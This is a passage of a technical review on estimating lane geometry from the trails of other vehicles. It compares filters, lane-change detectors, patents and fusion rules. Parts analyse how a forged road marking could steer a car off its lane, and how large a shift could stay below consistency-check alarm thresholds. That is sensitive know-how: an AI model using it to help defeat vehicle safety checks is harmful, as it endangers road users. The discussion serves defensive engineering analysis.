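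Suppose the filter's current estimate is a straight road, and a lead vehicle 50 m ahead is measured 1.25 m further left than predicted. A curvature of 0.001 per meter, a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, would account for this exactly, because ½ × 0.001 × 50² = 1.25. The lead vehicle moving 1.25 m to the left on a straight road would also account for it. The filter divides the difference among its unknowns according to how uncertain each one is. Because l_T stays nearly constant in its traffic model, the filter tends to treat the difference as a bend. Lundquist and Schön acknowledge that a lane change can look the same, which is a problem for any method of this type.

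The filter is an extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations by approximating them as linear around its latest estimate at each step. It estimates six quantities for the ego vehicle and the road, plus four for each lead vehicle. Since l_T is one of those four, the lead vehicle doesn't have to be in the ego vehicle's lane. A truck two lanes over can be just as useful, as long as it stays a steady distance from the marking.

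Lundquist and Schön drove a Volvo S80 with a radar and a camera for 78 minutes, 44 on a highway and 34 on rural roads, including some driving on snow-covered pavement. They accepted a lead vehicle only if both sensors detected it, and used the camera to improve the radar's bearing measurements. They then ran the recorded data through their own filter and two others, with and without the lead vehicles. The first comparison filter was similar to earlier published filters and used a simple model of the car's motion. The second combined their detailed car model with the standard road model.

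The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in curvature, in 10⁻³ per meter. The columns with lead vehicles cover the whole drive and use a lead vehicle whenever one could be tracked, about half the time.

| Method | Highway, without lead vehicles | Highway, with | Rural, without lead vehicles | Rural, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lundquist and Schön's filter | 0.189 | 0.184 | 1.18 | 1.13 |
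| Simple car model, standard road model | 0.230 | 0.228 | 2.91 | 2.84 |
| Detailed car model, standard road model | 0.205 | 0.210 | 1.94 | 2.01 |
| Camera's lane detection alone | 0.385 | – | 3.60 | – |

Lead vehicles cut the curvature error of Lundquist and Schön's filter by only about 3% on the highway and 4% on rural roads. If the highway error held constant over the next 60 m, it would misplace the lane by 0.33 m with lead vehicles and 0.34 m without them. Most of the gain over the camera came from modeling the ego vehicle's motion, which roughly halved the highway error even without data from other vehicles.

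This result probably understates what lead vehicles can contribute. The test measured curvature at the car's own position, which a car can already estimate well from its speed and yaw rate. A lead vehicle provides information about the road further ahead, which lane centering needs and a forged marking would falsify. The researchers also calculated their reference curvature from the path the test car drove, which favors methods that rely on the car's own motion.

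Distant lead vehicles can make the estimate worse. For the moments when a lead vehicle was present on rural roads, the error of Lundquist and Schön's filter was 1.48, compared with 1.18 for the whole drive without lead vehicles. They blame vehicles so far ahead that the road there curved differently from the road beside the ego vehicle. That explanation makes sense, but the two figures are weak evidence for it because they cover different stretches of road, and the road may have been harder to estimate when there was traffic. The last filter in the table is better evidence of harm because it got slightly worse with lead vehicles on both kinds of road over the same drive.

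A more distant vehicle gives a more precise curvature estimate, but the estimate is an average over a longer stretch of road, which may include the start of a bend. A bearing error of 0.3° corresponds to a curvature error of about 1.0 × 10⁻³ per meter for a vehicle 10 m ahead, but only 0.17 × 10⁻³ for one 60 m ahead, because the same bend changes the farther vehicle's bearing more. Lundquist and Schön suggest giving a lead vehicle less weight in the filter the further away it is. They had seen lead vehicles improve the same filter in shorter recordings where the traffic was closer.

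About half a minute into one rural recording, the camera misjudged the curvature, although the markings were excellent and the lead vehicles were close and clearly visible. Both comparison filters also had trouble there and seemed to follow the camera's error, but Lundquist and Schön's filter did not. All three had access to the lead vehicles, so adding traffic to the calculation was not enough to prevent the error. Lundquist and Schön's filter seems to have avoided it because it had a better model of the car's own motion. That model would help less against a forged marking once the car had begun to follow it, because the car's motion would then agree with the false line.

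### Combining several vehicles

With several vehicles in view, individual drivers' errors can partly cancel out, and the software can also estimate neighboring lanes. For example, Abramov and colleagues' GraphSLAM system does this on highways. SLAM stands for simultaneous localization and mapping, in which a machine maps its surroundings while working out its own position in them.

The method resembles a network of springs. Each measured point on a lane line, and each lane edge inferred from a vehicle, is a node. Each measurement is a spring that pulls a node toward the measured position, and more certain measurements have stiffer springs. The software finds the arrangement that minimizes the total strain,

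J = Σ eᵀΩe

where e is the difference between a measurement and the current arrangement, and Ω is the stiffness. Further springs hold the two edges inferred from one vehicle a lane width apart and keep successive edges along its trail in line. The software can switch off the springs along the trail if they come under too much strain, as happens when the vehicle changes lanes.

The system then fits lanes to the result in two stages. It estimates the shape of the road from the directions of all the nodes, whichever lane they belong to, and then finds the sideways position of each lane separately. A truck in the next lane can therefore help show how the ego vehicle's lane bends. This assumes that the lanes are parallel, and Abramov and colleagues concede that the model can't fully represent exits, entrances and junctions.

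They tested the system over 24 km of German highway in average traffic, using two cameras and radar, and compared its lane estimates with a precise map. The typical error for the car's own lane was 0.10 m beside the car, 0.28 m at 60 m and 0.64 m at 120 m. For neighboring lanes, the errors at the same positions were 0.21, 0.37 and 0.99 m. The production camera alone could detect the lane only up to 90 m, even in ideal conditions.

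These figures are for road markings and tracked vehicles used together, and the published comparison does not separate what each contributed. In one scene, the markings on the right of the lane were missing, and the system could estimate the lane only because it had tracked the truck in front. At long range, the estimate of the car's own lane depended most on the vehicle directly ahead and on any markings the better camera could see up to that vehicle. An error of 0.64 m at 120 m is small enough to tell which lane a distant car is in, but too large to reveal a false line that bends by half a meter at that distance.

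With enough traffic, software can find lanes from vehicles' trails alone. *Geo-ORBIT* (Tamaru, Li and Ran, 2026) does this with roadside cameras in Wisconsin. Trails are easier to build from a fixed camera than from a moving car, whose own motion has to be removed. The software tracks vehicles for 60 seconds and records each one's sideways position on the road. It counts the vehicles at each position and treats each peak in the count as a lane. A standard clustering method then assigns every trail to the nearest lane, and the software fits a spline to each lane's trails.

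Geo-ORBIT discards any lane with fewer than a minimum number of trails, so a single stray vehicle cannot create a lane. A small neural network sets the minimum for each site from features such as traffic speed and time of day. At four sites not used for training, 91% of the lanes Geo-ORBIT reported were real, up from 81% with fixed settings, but it found only 53% of the actual lanes. A simpler clustering method by Ren and colleagues found 68% of the lanes at those sites, and 68% of the lanes it reported were real.

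Across all versions and sites, Geo-ORBIT detected between 49% and 67% of the lanes. It missed lanes that few or no vehicles used during the minute of recording, and no choice of settings can recover a lane without traffic. At the ten sites with usable camera calibration, its average position error was 2.7 m, compared with 26 m for the public map it learned from. An error of 2.7 m is still most of a lane width, so a car could use a result like this to count lanes but not to steer.

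A minimum number of trails would be harder to apply in a moving car. Geo-ORBIT had between 67 and 534 vehicles at each site, while a car on a quiet road may detect only one or two. Requiring three trails for each lane would leave the car without a traffic estimate for much of the drive, but accepting one could let a single driver's mistake define the lane.

### Intersections and roads without markings

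Trails could be especially useful inside intersections, where lines cross each other or stop. In *Anytime Lane-Level Intersection Estimation Based on Trajectories of Other Traffic Participants*, Meyer, Walter and colleagues (2019) estimate the whole layout of an intersection from the paths of vehicles crossing it. Their software starts with a rough guess and randomly changes one feature at a time, such as the angle of a road or the number of lanes. It usually keeps a change if the new layout explains the paths better, and sometimes keeps a worse one so that it doesn't get stuck on a poor layout. Once the layout is settled, the software refines the course of each lane with the same method, which is called Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling.

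On 1,000 invented intersections, the average error in the lane centers was 14 cm, and the whole calculation took 140 milliseconds. On the layouts of 14 real intersections, the average error was 23 cm (18 cm for small intersections and 27 cm for large ones). *Fast Lane-Level Intersection Estimation using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling* (Meyer, Walter and Lauer, 2019) replaced the refinement step with a spline fit and cut the errors to 7 cm on invented intersections and 10 cm on real layouts. It used only three to five vehicles per lane, a number that a car waiting at a red light might well detect.

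These errors are smaller than one should expect on a real road. The intersection layouts were real, but the researchers simulated all the vehicles because no suitable recordings existed. Each simulated vehicle drove exactly along the center of its lane, and the researchers then added a random error of about 1 m to every measured position. Averaging fifty such measurements reduces the error to about 0.14 m. But real drivers tend to cut the same corner in the same direction, and if they all cut it by half a meter, the estimated lane will be off by half a meter no matter how many of them the car observes.

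Some roads have no lanes to recover. Khound and Chakraborty (2026), in *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic*, designed a steering method for Indian roads where markings are missing or drivers ignore them. Their software invents a lane from the vehicles around the car. On the left, it averages the positions of the nearby vehicles and the road edge, after allowing for vehicle width and a safe clearance. It weights each one by 1/d, where d is its distance from the car, so that close neighbors count most. It does the same on the right, and steers for the midpoint:

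y_ref = ½ (y_left + y_right)

Suppose a vehicle on the left is 3 m away and its clearance limit is 1.5 m from the ego vehicle's current line. The left road edge is 5 m away. The weighted average for the left side is (1.5/3 + 5/5) ÷ (1/3 + 1/5), or about 2.8 m. If the right side has only a road edge, 4 m away, the midpoint is 0.6 m to the right of the current line, and the ego vehicle moves over to give the vehicle on the left more room.

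Khound and Chakraborty tested this only in simulation, on a one-way road 10 m wide with ten other vehicles traveling at about 30 km/h. The car avoided collisions, helped by a second software layer that predicted the other vehicles' movements one second ahead. The invented lane is based on the neighboring vehicles' current positions, not their trails, so a vehicle that pulls in closer shifts it immediately. The lane marks the middle of the free space around the car, which on a marked road could easily lie across a lane line.

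## Telling a bend in the road from a vehicle changing lanes

Nearly all of these methods assume that the vehicles ahead stay in their lanes. When one of them moves left, it may be following a bend or leaving its lane. Lundquist and Schön acknowledged this ambiguity in their filter.

Suppose the lead vehicle is 40 m ahead of the ego vehicle and 1.0 m to the left. This measurement fits both a lead vehicle that has drifted 1.0 m to the left on a straight road and one that is following a left-hand bend with a radius of 800 m. A bend of radius R shifts a vehicle at distance x sideways by about x²/(2R), which here gives 40²/1,600 = 1.0 m.

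Mistaking a lane change for a bend takes the car off course as quickly as mistaking a bend for a lane change. If the car steers for an 800 m bend on a straight road, it is 0.25 m off after one second and 1.0 m off after two. The error grows at the same rate if the car drives straight on in an 800 m bend. In both cases, a RAV4 in a highway lane uses up its 0.735 m of room in about 1.7 seconds.

### What a second vehicle adds

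A second vehicle 80 m ahead can help show whether the road bends or the first vehicle is changing lanes. On a bend, the sideways shift grows with the square of the distance, so the second vehicle should be 4.0 m to the left. On a straight road, it should be directly ahead if its driver has kept to the lane. The 4 m difference is easy to measure because a bearing error of 0.3° shifts the measured position by only 0.42 m at that distance.

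The farther vehicle also helps to check whether the ego vehicle itself is pointing slightly to the right, in which case the shift grows in direct proportion to distance.

| Explanation | Vehicle 40 m ahead | Vehicle 80 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Road bends left with a radius of 800 m | 1.0 m left | 4.0 m left |
| Ego vehicle points 1.4° to the right in a straight lane | 1.0 m left | 2.0 m left |
| Lead vehicle has drifted on a straight road | 1.0 m left | 0 m |
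| Lead vehicle has drifted, and the farther vehicle is in the next lane to the left | 1.0 m left | 3.5 m left |

A farther vehicle that has been in the next lane all along is hard to distinguish from one following the bend, because their positions differ by only 0.5 m, about the size of the bearing error. To tell them apart, the software needs to have tracked the farther vehicle for several seconds. If that vehicle has been 3.5 m to the left throughout, it is in the next lane. In a bend, both vehicles start to turn at the same point on the road, and at 20 m/s the nearer one reaches it 2 seconds after the other.

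In *Road geometry estimation and vehicle tracking using a single track model*, Lundquist and Schön recorded a lane change by a vehicle 65 m ahead on a three-lane highway. Their filter's estimate of the vehicle's sideways position was reasonable but lagged behind the movement. On straight roads with several lead vehicles, the filter did no better than a simpler one. They attribute this to the other vehicles, which stayed in their lanes and kept the road estimate stable.

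In the same recordings, using lead vehicles cut the filter's curvature error by 20% over 15 minutes of highway driving and by 33% over 9 minutes on country roads, so engineers would not want to ignore these vehicles altogether. Both reductions are far larger than the 3% to 4% in the longer drive described earlier.

But there is not always a second vehicle, and the lead vehicle may hide it from the camera. Two drivers may also be taking the same exit. Their trails then agree, but they follow the bend of the exit ramp.

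### Other evidence and how long it takes

A car following the trail of the vehicle ahead has one headway to decide whether that vehicle followed a bend or changed lanes. Headway is the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point, which is 2 seconds in the example. After that time, the car reaches the point where the lead vehicle moved sideways, so any later evidence comes too late to stop the car from starting to follow the sideways movement.

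At this speed, the lead vehicle's heading is a poor way to tell a bend from a lane change. A vehicle 40 m further along an 800 m bend points 2.9° to the left of the ego vehicle. On a straight road, a vehicle that takes 5 seconds to move smoothly across a 3.5 m lane points about 2.8° to the left when it is 1.0 m across. The headings differ clearly only when the driver straightens up in the new lane, about 3 seconds later. Kia allows steering based on a preceding vehicle at up to 75 km/h, just above the speed in this example, so a speed limit of that kind does not remove the problem.

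Heading is much more useful in a traffic jam. At 5 m/s, the same 5-second lane change turns the vehicle by up to 12°. A bend would need a radius of less than 50 m to produce that heading 10 m ahead, which is far too tight for the main lanes of a highway. On a road known to be a highway, software could therefore rule out a bend.

A turn signal can indicate a lane change before the vehicle starts to move sideways. The lamp flashes only once or twice a second, so a camera may need a second or two to recognize the signal. Drivers also forget to signal, so a missing signal is weak evidence that the vehicle is staying in its lane.

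The ego vehicle's yaw rate reveals a bend almost immediately if the bend has already begun where the ego vehicle is. At 20 m/s, following a bend with a radius of 800 m means turning at 1.4° per second, which a gyroscope easily detects. If the bend begins between the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle, the yaw rate does not reveal it until the ego vehicle gets there, up to 2 seconds later. As with a forged marking, the yaw rate is also less useful once the ego vehicle starts following the lead vehicle, because it is then turning too.

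A lane change ends once the vehicle has moved sideways by one lane width, while a bend may continue for hundreds of meters. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 100 m during a 5-second lane change. Waiting for the change to finish is therefore too slow for steering, though it could help software remove bad sections from a stored trail.

### Cars that follow a vehicle out of the lane

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization funded by insurers, saw the mistake when it drove a BMW 5 Series, a Mercedes-Benz E-Class, a Volvo S90 and two Teslas on public roads (IIHS, 2018). Its drivers noticed that some of the cars tended to follow the vehicle ahead into the exit lane in slow traffic, although the driver meant to stay on the highway.

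This was an observation by the drivers, not a counted trial, and IIHS did not say which cars did it or how often. IIHS did count results on curves and hills, but in trials with no other vehicles around. The observation is still informative because it comes from slow traffic, where the geometry should make a departing vehicle easiest to recognize. These cars may have had no rule for rejecting a departing vehicle, or their rule may have been too lenient.

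Toyota warns of the same behavior in its manual for Lane Tracing Assist. The ego vehicle may change lanes along with a preceding or surrounding vehicle, sway when that vehicle sways, or follow it out of the lane. It may also leave the lane because the other vehicle is driving very close to a lane line. A lane-change detector wouldn't catch that last case, because the other vehicle can stay in its lane while the ego vehicle, copying its path with some error, crosses the line.

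Toyota's system also sounds a buzzer when the car is likely to leave its lane, which should help while the lines are faintly visible. If the lines have disappeared and the software is relying only on the other vehicle's path, it may have no separate estimate of the lane to compare with the car's position. The manual shows that Toyota considers these errors possible, but not how common they are.

AAA's more recent traffic-jam tests do not settle that either. The test drivers had a button labeled "Lead Following", but it was for problems with speed control, so a car that steered to follow a departing vehicle would have been counted among the 151 general lane-centering problems. The drivers also stayed in the third lane from the left whenever possible, which on a wide highway is often not the lane next to the exits, so the cars probably had fewer chances to make this mistake than in ordinary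 driving. AAA did record a description of each event, and often the other vehicle involved, so someone could still search those records for cases of this mistake.

A carmaker can avoid the problem by designing the system not to rely on another vehicle alone for steering. According to the Honda manual page *Traffic Jam Assist*, the function suspends itself when it fails to detect lane lines. The driver may then lose assistance in a traffic jam.

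### Detecting a lane change

A filter that uses lead vehicles needs a setting for how much sideways movement to expect from them. Schön, Eidehall and Gustafsson show the trade-off in *Lane departure detection for improved road geometry estimation*, using a recording with two vehicles ahead. With a low setting, the filter treated sideways movement as a change in the road, so it responded quickly at the end of a bend, but its estimate went wrong when one of the vehicles changed lanes. With a high setting, the lane change caused little error, but the filter responded slowly to the end of the bend.

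Their solution was to keep the setting low and raise it for a single vehicle when that vehicle seems to be leaving its lane. At each step t, the software calculates sₜ, the sideways distance between where the filter expected the vehicle and where the sensors found it. It then updates a running total:

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + sₜ − ν

The allowance ν absorbs ordinary wandering and measurement noise. The software resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises an alarm if it rises above a threshold h. This method is called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test. For example, suppose ν is 0.2 m, h is 1.0 m, and the total is updated ten times a second. A vehicle that stays 0.5 m from its expected position adds 0.3 m to the total at each update and triggers the alarm after 0.4 seconds. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

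In 35 minutes of real traffic, the detector caught 35 lane departures, missed 3 and raised 27 false alarms. It caught 92% of the departures, but 44% of its alarms were false. Most of the false alarms came from sharp bends, which the detector mistook for lane departures.

Schön and colleagues were not much concerned about false alarms, because a false alarm only makes their filter rely less on one vehicle for a few seconds, while a missed departure damages the road estimate much more. That reasoning holds while the camera can still see the lines. But if a car is steering by the lead vehicle alone, a false alarm in a sharp bend could remove its only guide just when it needs to turn.

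They also found a way to repair the estimate after the delay. The software stores recent measurements, and when an alarm comes, it goes back to the estimated start of the lane change and recalculates everything with the higher setting. The road estimate then jumps to roughly where it should have been. But recalculating cannot undo any steering the car has already done based on the old estimate.

*Road Geometry Estimation Using a Precise Clothoid Road Model and Observations of Moving Vehicles* (2014) instead proposes a multiple-model filter, which estimates the road while working out whether each vehicle is keeping its lane or changing it. In one common version of such filters, the software runs both possibilities in parallel and averages the results, weighted by probability. Schön and colleagues object to averaging because a vehicle is either changing lanes or not, so an average describes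 neither case. This objection is serious for steering, because if the two possibilities are equally likely, the average path goes halfway toward the next lane.

### Rules for rejecting a vehicle

Some designs use a fixed limit to decide whether to ignore a vehicle. Hammarstrand, Fatemi and colleagues, in *Long-range road geometry estimation using moving vehicles and road-side observations*, compare each vehicle's heading with the predicted direction of the road at that point. They ignore the vehicle if the two differ by more than 2.25 times the expected error. They set the expected error at 1.75° plus 1.5° for every 100 m of distance, so the limit at 40 m is about 5.3°.

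The smooth 5-second lane change in the earlier example reaches a heading angle of at most about 3.2° at 20 m/s, so the heading rule would not catch it. At that speed, a lane change would have to take less than about 3 seconds to exceed the limit. The rule might work better in slow traffic, but this filter starts only above 70 km/h. Hammarstrand and colleagues also left exits and forks out of their road model, and they acknowledge that a lead vehicle taking an exit can cause errors. In their first set of highway recordings, the complete system placed the road 100 m ahead to within half a lane width 97% of the time, but they did not report how many lane changes the heading rule caught.

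Two patents describe other rules, but they are not evidence that any car on sale uses those rules.

*Method and system for estimating road lane geometry* (Kramadhari and Barth, 2024), a patent held by Continental, describes software that uses other vehicles to extend the lane beyond the camera's range. The software draws a strip one lane wide around a vehicle's trail, then extends the strip and the lane seen by the camera until they meet. If they overlap by more than 50% of their width, it joins them. If they overlap by about half, it assumes a lane change and discards the strip. If they overlap by less than 15%, it adds an extra lane, which may be an exit or a turning lane.

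In a 3.5 m lane, a minimum overlap of 50% allows the trail to be up to 1.75 m off center. The lead vehicle's trail in the worked example is 1.0 m to the left, so it overlaps by 71% and would pass. The patent also suggests a stricter minimum of 80%, which would reject it. But if the road did bend just beyond the camera's range, a straight extension of the visible lane would miss the trail by the same 1.0 m, and the stricter minimum would reject a correct trail.

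The same patent adds a check against the edge of the road. Radar can detect curbs, guide posts and guardrails, and the software rejects any strip with more than 25% of its width outside them, or about 0.9 m for a 3.5 m lane. This detects a driver who pulls off the road, but not one who changes lanes between the guardrails. It may also miss a driver who takes an exit, because the guardrail often curves away along the ramp. Where roadworks send traffic through a gap in the median barrier, the check could reject the strips of drivers who are going the right way.

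The overlap rules also depend on the camera detecting the lane. Many production cars steer by the vehicle ahead when the camera finds no lines, but the rules then have no lane to compare that vehicle's trail with. If the camera detects a forged marking as a lane line, a driver ahead who correctly ignores it will appear to be changing lanes, and the software may discard the trail that could have exposed the forgery.

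In *Wayfinding method and device*, a General Motors patent, Schmidt and Berninger (2015) describe a car that receives the positions of vehicles ahead by radio and reconstructs each one's route. It discards any route that never comes within a lane width of its own, since that vehicle must be in another lane, and averages the rest. The more vehicles contribute, the more weight the software gives the average relative to the camera data. Schmidt and Berninger concede that the lead vehicle may not be driving correctly, but expect one driver's error to have only a slight effect on the average.

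How much one vehicle's lane change distorts the average route depends on how many routes are averaged. A vehicle that starts in the ego vehicle's lane and then leaves it has been close enough to pass the lane test, so its route is included. Once it is 3.5 m to the side, it shifts the average of five routes by 0.7 m and the average of two by 1.75 m. With three or more routes, using the median instead of the average would largely remove the influence of a single departing vehicle, but it would not help if two of three vehicles were taking the same exit.

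## Deciding between painted lines and traffic when they disagree

Suppose the software has a clean trail from the vehicle ahead and has ruled out a lane change. The trail runs straight on, but the lines the camera detects bend to the right. The software has two estimates of the same lane and needs one path to steer along. If the lines are forged but clearly detected, the method of combining the two estimates determines how far the lines can pull the car.

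### Four ways to combine the estimates

Under a fallback rule like Mazda's, a clear forged line controls the steering completely.

A weighted average uses both estimates and gives more weight to the one with the smaller expected error. If the lines put the lane center at y_L with an error of σ_L, and the trail puts it at y_T with an error of σ_T, the result is

y = (y_L/σ_L² + y_T/σ_T²) / (1/σ_L² + 1/σ_T²)

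Each σ is a standard deviation, the typical size of a random error. Kalman filters repeat a similar calculation with every new measurement. The method works well if the errors are random and the software estimates their sizes correctly. The software badly underestimates the error of a forged line, because the line detector bases its error estimate on how visible the paint is, and a forger can use fresh paint that is easy to detect.

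A system that selects by estimated reliability predicts how trustworthy each source is at the moment and steers only by the one it rates highest. A forged line therefore controls the steering either completely or not at all.

A consistency check measures the disagreement in units of its expected error:

z = |y_L − y_T| / √(σ_L² + σ_T²)

The software raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold, for example 3. Until then the car keeps steering by the lines, so it will fully follow a forged line that keeps z below the threshold.

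### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a forged marking shifts the detected lane 0.8 m to the right, and the line detector's reported error is 0.1 m. One vehicle ahead has kept to the true lane, and its trail has an error of 0.35 m.

In the weighted average, the lines have a weight of 1/0.1² = 100 and the trail has a weight of 1/0.35² ≈ 8. The lines therefore have 92% of the total weight, and the car steers for a point 0.74 m from the true center. The trail makes almost no difference, and a RAV4, which has 0.735 m of room on each side in a highway lane, would still reach the edge of the lane.

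The consistency check does no better, because the disagreement is 0.8/√(0.1² + 0.35²) = 2.2 standard deviations, which is below the alarm threshold of 3.

More vehicles help if their errors are independent. Averaging four trails halves the error to 0.175 m and raises the disagreement to 4.0. But drivers often err in the same direction. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two trails, the average of n trails has an error of

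σ_T √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n]

With ρ = 0.5, four trails have an average error of 0.28 m, and the disagreement is only 2.7.

| Trails | Error of the weighted average | Disagreement | Smallest shift that raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.74 m | 2.2 | 1.09 m |
| Four, independent | 0.60 m | 4.0 | 0.60 m |
| Four, correlation 0.5 | 0.71 m | 2.7 | 0.88 m |

If the vehicles' errors had a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred vehicles would not trigger the alarm, because the shared part of the error never averages out and the disagreement levels off just below 3.

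The last column shows how large a shift a careful forger could make without being detected. Of the three cases, only the one with four independent trails would reveal a shift just large enough to take a RAV4 to the edge of a highway lane. On the narrower local road, where the RAV4 has 0.285 m of room, none of the three would reveal a shift that took it to the lane edge.

Software that wrongly treated the correlated trails as independent would calculate 4.0, which is above the threshold of 3, and catch this forgery. But if errors follow a bell curve, the same mistake would raise the rate of false alarms on genuine lines from about one comparison in 370 to about one in 25.

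### How much drivers wander

*A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) provides measurements to compare with the 0.35 m figure. It combined nine studies of alcohol and driving in which volunteers drove a 100 km highway circuit at 95 km/h. When sober, the 182 drivers had an average standard deviation in sideways position of 19.6 cm, with study averages ranging from 17.0 to 22.3 cm.

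Measurement error adds to this. For a vehicle 30 m ahead at 20 m/s, the bearing and gyroscope errors assumed earlier contribute 0.16 m and 0.04 m. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a total of 0.26 m. At 60 m the total is 0.40 m. An error of 0.35 m is therefore reasonable for a gap between 30 m and 60 m, and slightly pessimistic for a short one. Even with an error of 0.26 m, a single trail would give a disagreement of 2.9, still just below the alarm threshold.

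Ordinary drivers probably wander more than these volunteers, who were told to hold a steady position and had an instructor beside them. The measure also leaves out a driver's habitual offset, so someone who always keeps exactly 0.3 m left of center would score zero.

Habitual offsets matter most when drivers share them. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), a study of how people steer, drivers kept to the right of center on average. Their mean offset was more than three times as large in curves as on straights, while its standard deviation was about a fifth as large. Several vehicles in a bend may therefore be off center by a similar amount.

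Traffic jams produce another shared offset. Neis and Beyerer (2024), in *A Two-Level Stochastic Model for the Lateral Movement of Vehicles*, examined lead vehicles in 15 hours of recordings from German highways. In slow traffic, vehicles in the left lane kept further left and those in the center lane kept further right, which leaves a corridor for emergency vehicles. The effect was smaller at higher speeds. Four vehicles ahead in a German jam could therefore all be off center in the same direction and still be positioned correctly. Mercedes-Benz may be referring to this behavior when it writes that its system can use surrounding traffic to guide a car away from the lane center.

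### Weights in a working filter

Engineers may give trails far less weight than they have in the worked example. In their master's thesis *Nonlinear Bayesian Filtering for Road Geometry Estimation Using Multi-Source Observations*, supervised at Volvo Trucks, Elster and Henrysson (2026) built a filter that combines lane markings, road edges, barriers, map data and vehicle trails. They set the sideways error to at least 0.1 m for markings and at least 1.5 m for trails.

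Since weight depends on the square of the error, a nearby marking detected with full confidence gets 225 times the weight of a nearby trail. With those two errors in the worked example, the car would steer 0.80 m off center, and the disagreement would be only 0.5 standard deviations. The filter also divides a marking's assumed error by the square of the detector's confidence score, so halving the confidence makes the error four times as large. This sensibly reduces the weight of worn paint, but it gives the most weight to crisp markings, even forged ones.

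The thesis also uses a gate, a rule that rejects any measurement too far from the filter's current estimate of the road. Only 2.5% of sound measurements should exceed the limit, which is about 2.2 standard deviations for a single value. The gate might reject a forged line that appeared abruptly, but a line that bent away gradually could pull the estimate along with it. The gate would then start to reject measurements of vehicles that stayed in the true lane.

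Elster and Henrysson report that the gate rejected a large proportion of vehicle trails on the highway, which they attribute to lane changes and exits. That explanation is plausible for ordinary roads.

Adding vehicle trails and map data improved the filter's accuracy on the highway, mainly beyond 50 m. With all sources in use, the typical error stayed below 0.7 m even 150 m ahead. But the reference for this test came from the detected lane markings, so the test could not have shown any benefit from trails where the markings were misleading.

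### Choosing the more reliable source

*Multisource Fusion for Robust Road Detection Using Online Estimated Reliabilities* (2018) describes a system that treats the lane markings, the leading vehicle and a digital map as separate sources. Classifiers, programs that learn categories from examples, estimate each source's reliability from the current sensor data, the source's recent performance and the driving context. The system then uses only the most reliable sources. On recordings of real driving, this raised the availability of automated driving, roughly the share of time it can operate, by up to 7 percentage points compared with averaging.

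Related work describes how such classifiers learn. *Learning of lane information reliability for intelligent vehicles* (2016) scores each source by the angle between the road course that source estimates and the path a human driver took. *Improving Ego-Lane Detection by Incorporating Source Reliability* (Nguyen, Spehr and colleagues, 2018) adds a step that stabilizes the scores over time.

The gain of 7 points is good evidence that selection handles ordinary failures, such as markings that are hard to see, better than averaging does, but it is not much evidence of how selection handles forged lines. The classifiers were trained on recordings of normal driving, where a bright, complete line is usually reliable. A forged line can have the same features, and the camera will have a good recent record from the real lines before it. If the classifier chooses the forged line, the car is off by the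 full 0.8 m, slightly worse than with the weighted average.

The angle measure can also miss errors. If a false lane runs parallel to the true one, the angle between them is zero. The error would show only where the false lane departs from the true one, and even there, a shift of 0.8 m over 30 m of road is an angle of just 1.5°.

Engineers could add forged markings to the training examples, along with the disagreement between the lines and the traffic. The classifier might then learn to treat a clear line that every driver ignores as suspicious. It would need many such examples, and very few occur on real roads, so most would have to come from simulation.

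### Two patents that compare paint with traffic

The patent application *Methods and Systems for Estimating Lanes for a Vehicle* (2023) describes something close to a full consistency check. The software estimates the lanes separately from markings and from the trails of other vehicles, compares the two estimates, and produces a final estimate with a confidence score. If both estimates have high confidence but cross each other, the software may classify the lane as blocked. If they run parallel at a sensible distance, its confidence rises.

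The application also suggests minimum amounts of evidence, which are at least 8 trails from 10 recorded drives past the same place on a highway and at least 5 from 10 in a suburban area. Markings should appear in at least 80% or 90% of the drives. If there are too few trails, the process stops and waits for more recordings. If there are enough trails but no reliable markings, it uses the trails alone.

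Those numbers suit a map built up over days or weeks. A marking forged this morning would appear in perhaps one drive out of ten, and the software would discard it as a false detection, which gives the map strong protection. A car approaching the marking for the first time has only its own camera and the few vehicles in view, so it would benefit only if it carried the finished map.

BMW's patent, *Method, Computer Program Product, and Driver Assistance System* (Gonzalez, Mehringer and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to letting traffic override the painted lines. It describes software that divides the road into segments and groups the vehicle trails in each segment by shape. The software takes the shape that most vehicles followed as the shape of the road, then chooses the set of lanes that best fits the trails. The patent gives missing, faded and false markings as reasons for this approach,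 along with roadworks and accidents where traffic forms new lanes regardless of the paint.

A forged line would not directly affect this method, since the calculation can run without markings. But the traffic could mislead it if most of the vehicles are taking an exit. As with the earlier patents, cars on sale may not work this way.

### The cost of false alarms

Drivers will switch off a check that often gives false alarms. The most useful figures come from *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested LaneGuard, a system that compares the detected lane with the shape of the road on Google Maps or OpenStreetMap.

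LaneGuard takes the planned route from the map, smooths it if necessary and shifts it sideways to pass through the car's position, because these maps show roads and not individual lanes. It then measures the area between the route and the detected lane center over the next 20 m:

δ = ∫₀²⁰ |y_route(x) − y_lane(x)| dx

An alarm sounds when the area exceeds about 90 m², which corresponds to an average gap of 4.5 m. In normal driving the area averaged around 30 m², or a gap of 1.5 m.

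The researchers tested it on the 80 attack scenarios from the Dirty Road Patch study, and it detected 89% with either map. On 11,558 five-second clips of normal driving, it had a false positive rate of 12%. If that rate held in everyday use, the alarm would be on for about 7 minutes in every hour, and because forged markings are so rare, practically every alarm would be false.

Combining results from several consecutive images did not help. An error in the car's estimated position or heading persists from one image to the next, so the extra images add little new information. LaneGuard had no false alarms in a separate road test, but the test lasted only about a minute, covering 2 km at about 120 km/h.

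Using trails instead of a map should avoid some of LaneGuard's false alarms. One common cause was a satellite position matched to the wrong point on the map, which made a bend seem to start too early. Another was a car pointing slightly away from the direction of the road. Neither problem should create a large disagreement between a trail and a painted line, because both are measured from the same car. However, trails introduce errors when other vehicles change lanes or take an exit, which a map does not.

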